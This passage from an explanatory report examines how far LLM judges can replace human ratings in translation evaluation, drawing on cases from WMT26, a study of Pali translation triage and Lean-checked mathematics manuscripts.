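Small samples are a problem even when they are random. The usual significance test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, and it has to estimate λ from the same few ratings. In simulations with heavy-tailed data and few ratings, Gao and colleagues found that this test could produce too many false positives. For small samples, they suggest a permutation test, which is more reliable but less likely to detect a real difference.

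The correction also treats the human ratings as the truth. If the raters and the judge both accept a masculine default, the corrected estimate will contain the same bias. The method does not model disagreement between raters, which can be large.

If the judge changes later, the developer can run the new one on the passages that people have already rated and measure its error again. A change to the generator takes more work, because no one has rated its new outputs.

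When a system chooses translations by the judge's score, the judge can overstate the quality of the ones chosen, even if its errors average zero on ordinary translations. People therefore need to rate a random sample of the translations the system actually outputs.

A sample that gives an accurate average can still miss rare faults. If 200 randomly chosen translations contain no invented sentences, up to 1.5 percent of all translations could still have them, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which would be 15,000 in a million.

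### Why a judge no better than the generator saves at most half

There may be no stronger model to judge the newest models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this problem by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt. Its main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

A simplified case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose every output is either right or wrong, and the developer wants to know what share is right. People label a random sample without mistakes, and there are plenty of unlabeled outputs. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts are right no more often than the generator's outputs.

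Suppose the generator is right on 90 of 100 outputs and the judge's verdict is right on 90 of them too. The number of labels saved depends on which 10 outputs the judge gets wrong:

| Bad outputs it accepts | Good outputs it rejects | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 44% |
| 2 | 8 | 34% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the best case, the judge catches all 10 bad outputs, but half of the outputs it rejects are good. The saving is then 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the generator's accuracy, which stays below one half but approaches it as p approaches 1. In the worst case, the judge accepts every output, including the 10 bad ones. Its verdicts are right 90 percent of the time, but they save no labels because they are all the same. A judge with the same blind spots as the generator would come close to this.

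The limit doesn't apply to a much better judge. One that accepted only one of the bad outputs and rejected only one of the good ones would save 79 percent of the labels. But a judge can be better than the generator and still save less than half. In the earlier example of a generation-verification gap, the generator was right 60 percent of the time and the judge 82 percent, but the judge would save only 39 percent of the labels.

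Translation doesn't fit this simplified case exactly, because quality comes in degrees and developers often want to compare two systems instead of measuring one. One half is therefore only a rough guide to the share of human ratings a judge can replace. Still, it suggests that a model grading its own translations is unlikely to replace most of the human ratings, particularly if it approves its own mistakes.

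### Deciding what people should read

So far, people have rated a random sample to measure average quality. If the aim is to fix bad translations, they should instead read the ones most likely to be wrong. Metzger (2026) tested this with Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* Few people can translate Pali well, so a project that translates thousands of passages can have only some of them checked.

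Three capable but not top-of-the-line models each translated 15,493 passages, producing 46,479 translations. A panel of three stronger models then labeled 3,000 of these as valid or as having a minor or major error, with a published human translation for reference. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labeled 500 of them himself.

The main method tested ranked translations by risk, using only the Pali and the translation. Metzger had two sets of judges score each of the 3,000 translations with a GEMBA prompt. The strong judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The peer judges were the three models that produced the translations and a fourth of similar ability, and none of them scored its own translations. In the table, AUC is the chance that a random translation with a major error gets a higher risk score than a random translation without one, so guessing would give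 0.5.

| Judges | Major errors found in the riskiest 10% (panel labels) | AUC, panel labels | AUC, Metzger's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 81.6% | 0.970 | 0.924 |
| Peer | 61.4% | 0.885 | 0.789 |

Reading a random 10 percent would find about 10 percent of the major errors, so both sets of judges were useful. But the three strong judges were the same models that had labeled the errors. They could see a human translation when labeling but not when scoring, but any misreading they made both times would raise their result. Metzger's own labels are the better test. The strong judges did worse on those, but so did the peer judges, which hadn't labeled anything. Metzger had deliberately filled his 500 with difficult and disputed cases, which probably explains much of the drop.

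Metzger found 91 major errors in the 500 translations. The 50 translations that the strong judges rated riskiest contained only 47 percent of them. That figure understates how well the judges did, because even a perfect ranking would have reached only 55 percent. Of the 50 translations, 43 contained a major error.

Cheaper signals were less accurate. One score combined how rare the Pali wording was with how much a translation differed from the other two models' versions. Metzger estimates that the fifth of all translations with the riskiest scores would contain 61 percent of the major errors. Translating the English back into Pali added very little. A reduced version of COMETKiwi ranked the translations almost at random.

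A sample that favors risky translations overstates the error rate of the full collection. The panel found major errors in 6.9 percent of the 3,000 labeled translations, but Metzger had oversampled those flagged by a preliminary risk score. After he weighted each risk group by its share of the full collection, the estimate fell to 2.9 percent. Passages can have unequal chances of selection, as long as the developer knows those chances and corrects for them.

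A low-risk group can also contain many errors if it is large. Of the 500 translations with the highest preliminary scores, 140 (28 percent) had major errors. In the lowest-scoring fifth, only 1.8 percent did, but that fifth had 9,295 translations, so it would contain about 167 with major errors. A team that can read only 300 translations would do well to include some that look safe, because it has no other way to find the errors the judge misses.

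### Finding passages that need no check

The opposite problem is to pick out translations that can go straight to readers. WMT26 (2026) made this a separate task, in which judges had to label each passage as error-free or not, without a reference. A passage counted as error-free if human raters gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors.

WMT26 scored the judges by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. If 90 percent of passages contain errors, a judge that rejects everything is right 90 percent of the time but gets an MCC of zero. By the earlier rule about saving ratings, a judge with an MCC of 0.6 would save about 36 percent of the ratings needed to estimate the share of error-free passages.

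Most judges give a score, so a developer has to choose a cut-off above which passages count as error-free. *Pterodactyl*, which describes one of the entries, explains why a cut-off based on last year's ratings may be wrong. In 2026, raters saw three translations side by side for the first time, which could make them stricter or more lenient. The team therefore looked for a prompt whose results stayed nearly as good when the cut-off moved a little, even if another prompt did slightly better at its best cut-off.

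The team had an even harder problem with Northern Sámi, which none of them speaks. As a substitute for rated translations, they took 2,000 text segments and damaged half of them by deleting words, adding random ones, changing punctuation or inserting source text. This tests whether a judge detects such damage, but not whether it detects a fluent mistranslation, which is the more worrying error. The team describes the test set as somewhat artificial.

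A company that publishes the passages its model approves, without having people check them, mostly needs to know how many of those passages are bad. To estimate this, people only have to rate a random sample of them. If they find errors in 10 out of 200, the true rate is probably between about 3 and 9 percent. The company can then decide whether that rate is acceptable, which it might be for translated hotel reviews but not for medicine labels.

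### What simple checks caught in WMT's machine-made references

WMT's 2026 references are a good test of how far rule checks can make up for missing human ratings. Humans had no part in producing the references for ten of the 16 main language pairs. Kanojia and colleagues generated up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents and at first chose the one with the best average rank under MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL.

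A language detector then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language. These included 54 of the 198 Kazakh documents, mostly written in Russian, and 63 of the 198 Belarusian documents, mostly written in Ukrainian. Someone who read ten random documents from the whole set would probably have seen none of the flagged translations, while someone who read ten random Kazakh documents would almost certainly have seen at least one.

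The team partly solved this by choosing among the top three candidates based on their similarity to each other, but 87 documents were still flagged because several candidates could be in the same wrong language. Having GPT-5.5 edit every document left only 19 flagged, but it rewrote more than 98 percent of the documents when fewer than 5 percent had the fault.

The team's solution was to subtract a penalty during selection:

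adjusted score = standardized MetricX score − 3 × the detector's confidence that the language is wrong

Standardizing puts the scores of one document's candidates on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 1. If the detector is 90 percent confident that a Kazakh candidate is in Russian, the candidate's score drops by 2.7 standard deviations. With this penalty, the detector flagged no documents. When the team removed the penalty, 162 wrong-language documents came back, but the average MetricX score improved slightly. The team therefore could not have found these mistakes from the judge's score alone.

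The detector makes mistakes too. It confuses Indonesian with Malay, and nine of the original 154 documents were in correct Indonesian. For that language, the penalty sometimes pushed down good candidates. Kanojia and colleagues trust checks of document structure most, such as whether the right number of paragraphs survived, because these are exact, and they trust language detection second. They used human ratings from 2025 to choose a judge, but not to predict human scores in 2026. They used the judge's scores only after the simple checks had ruled out some candidates.

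Even so, none of these checks could catch the selector preferring a worse translation in the right language, and the human evaluation showed that it had done so. Raters scored the chosen translations alongside WMT's other entries. Where the selector had kept a frontier model's translation, the score was within 2 points of the strongest systems. Where it had kept one by an open model specialized in translation, the score was 14 to 17 points below the strongest systems, and 24 points below on transcripts of speech. Harder documents don't explain the gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored almost the same on both groups.

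The earlier finding that these references rank systems about as well as human ones doesn't cover the ten language pairs without human references, where substitutes are needed most. WMT labels each pair's references as human, edited machine output or fully automatic, so that researchers can analyze the types separately. It used automatic scores to help entrants check that their uploads had worked, but based the official results on human ratings.

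### When a computer can check the answer

A program can determine whether a mathematical proof is correct, though it can't do this for a translation. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes out the theorem and every step of the proof, and a small program checks that each step follows. The check doesn't depend on how convincing the argument looks or whether the same model wrote the proof and the code. A model can therefore use Lean to check its own proofs without the shared blind spots that make self-assessment unreliable elsewhere.

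In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements, Retraction Watch reports.

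About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three that were withdrawn did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. The withdrawals are therefore not evidence against formal checking. A complete Lean proof would have exposed a sign error, because the step that depended on it would have failed.

However, a paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems, or 13 percent, lacks even a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered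 every main result.

Someone therefore still has to compare the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper. Xena recommends several tests before relying on Lean code written by AI, and notes that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's collection. Comparing the theorems takes mathematical judgment, but much less than checking a long proof line by line. Checking a translation also means comparing its meaning with the source, but that comparison is nearly all of the work.
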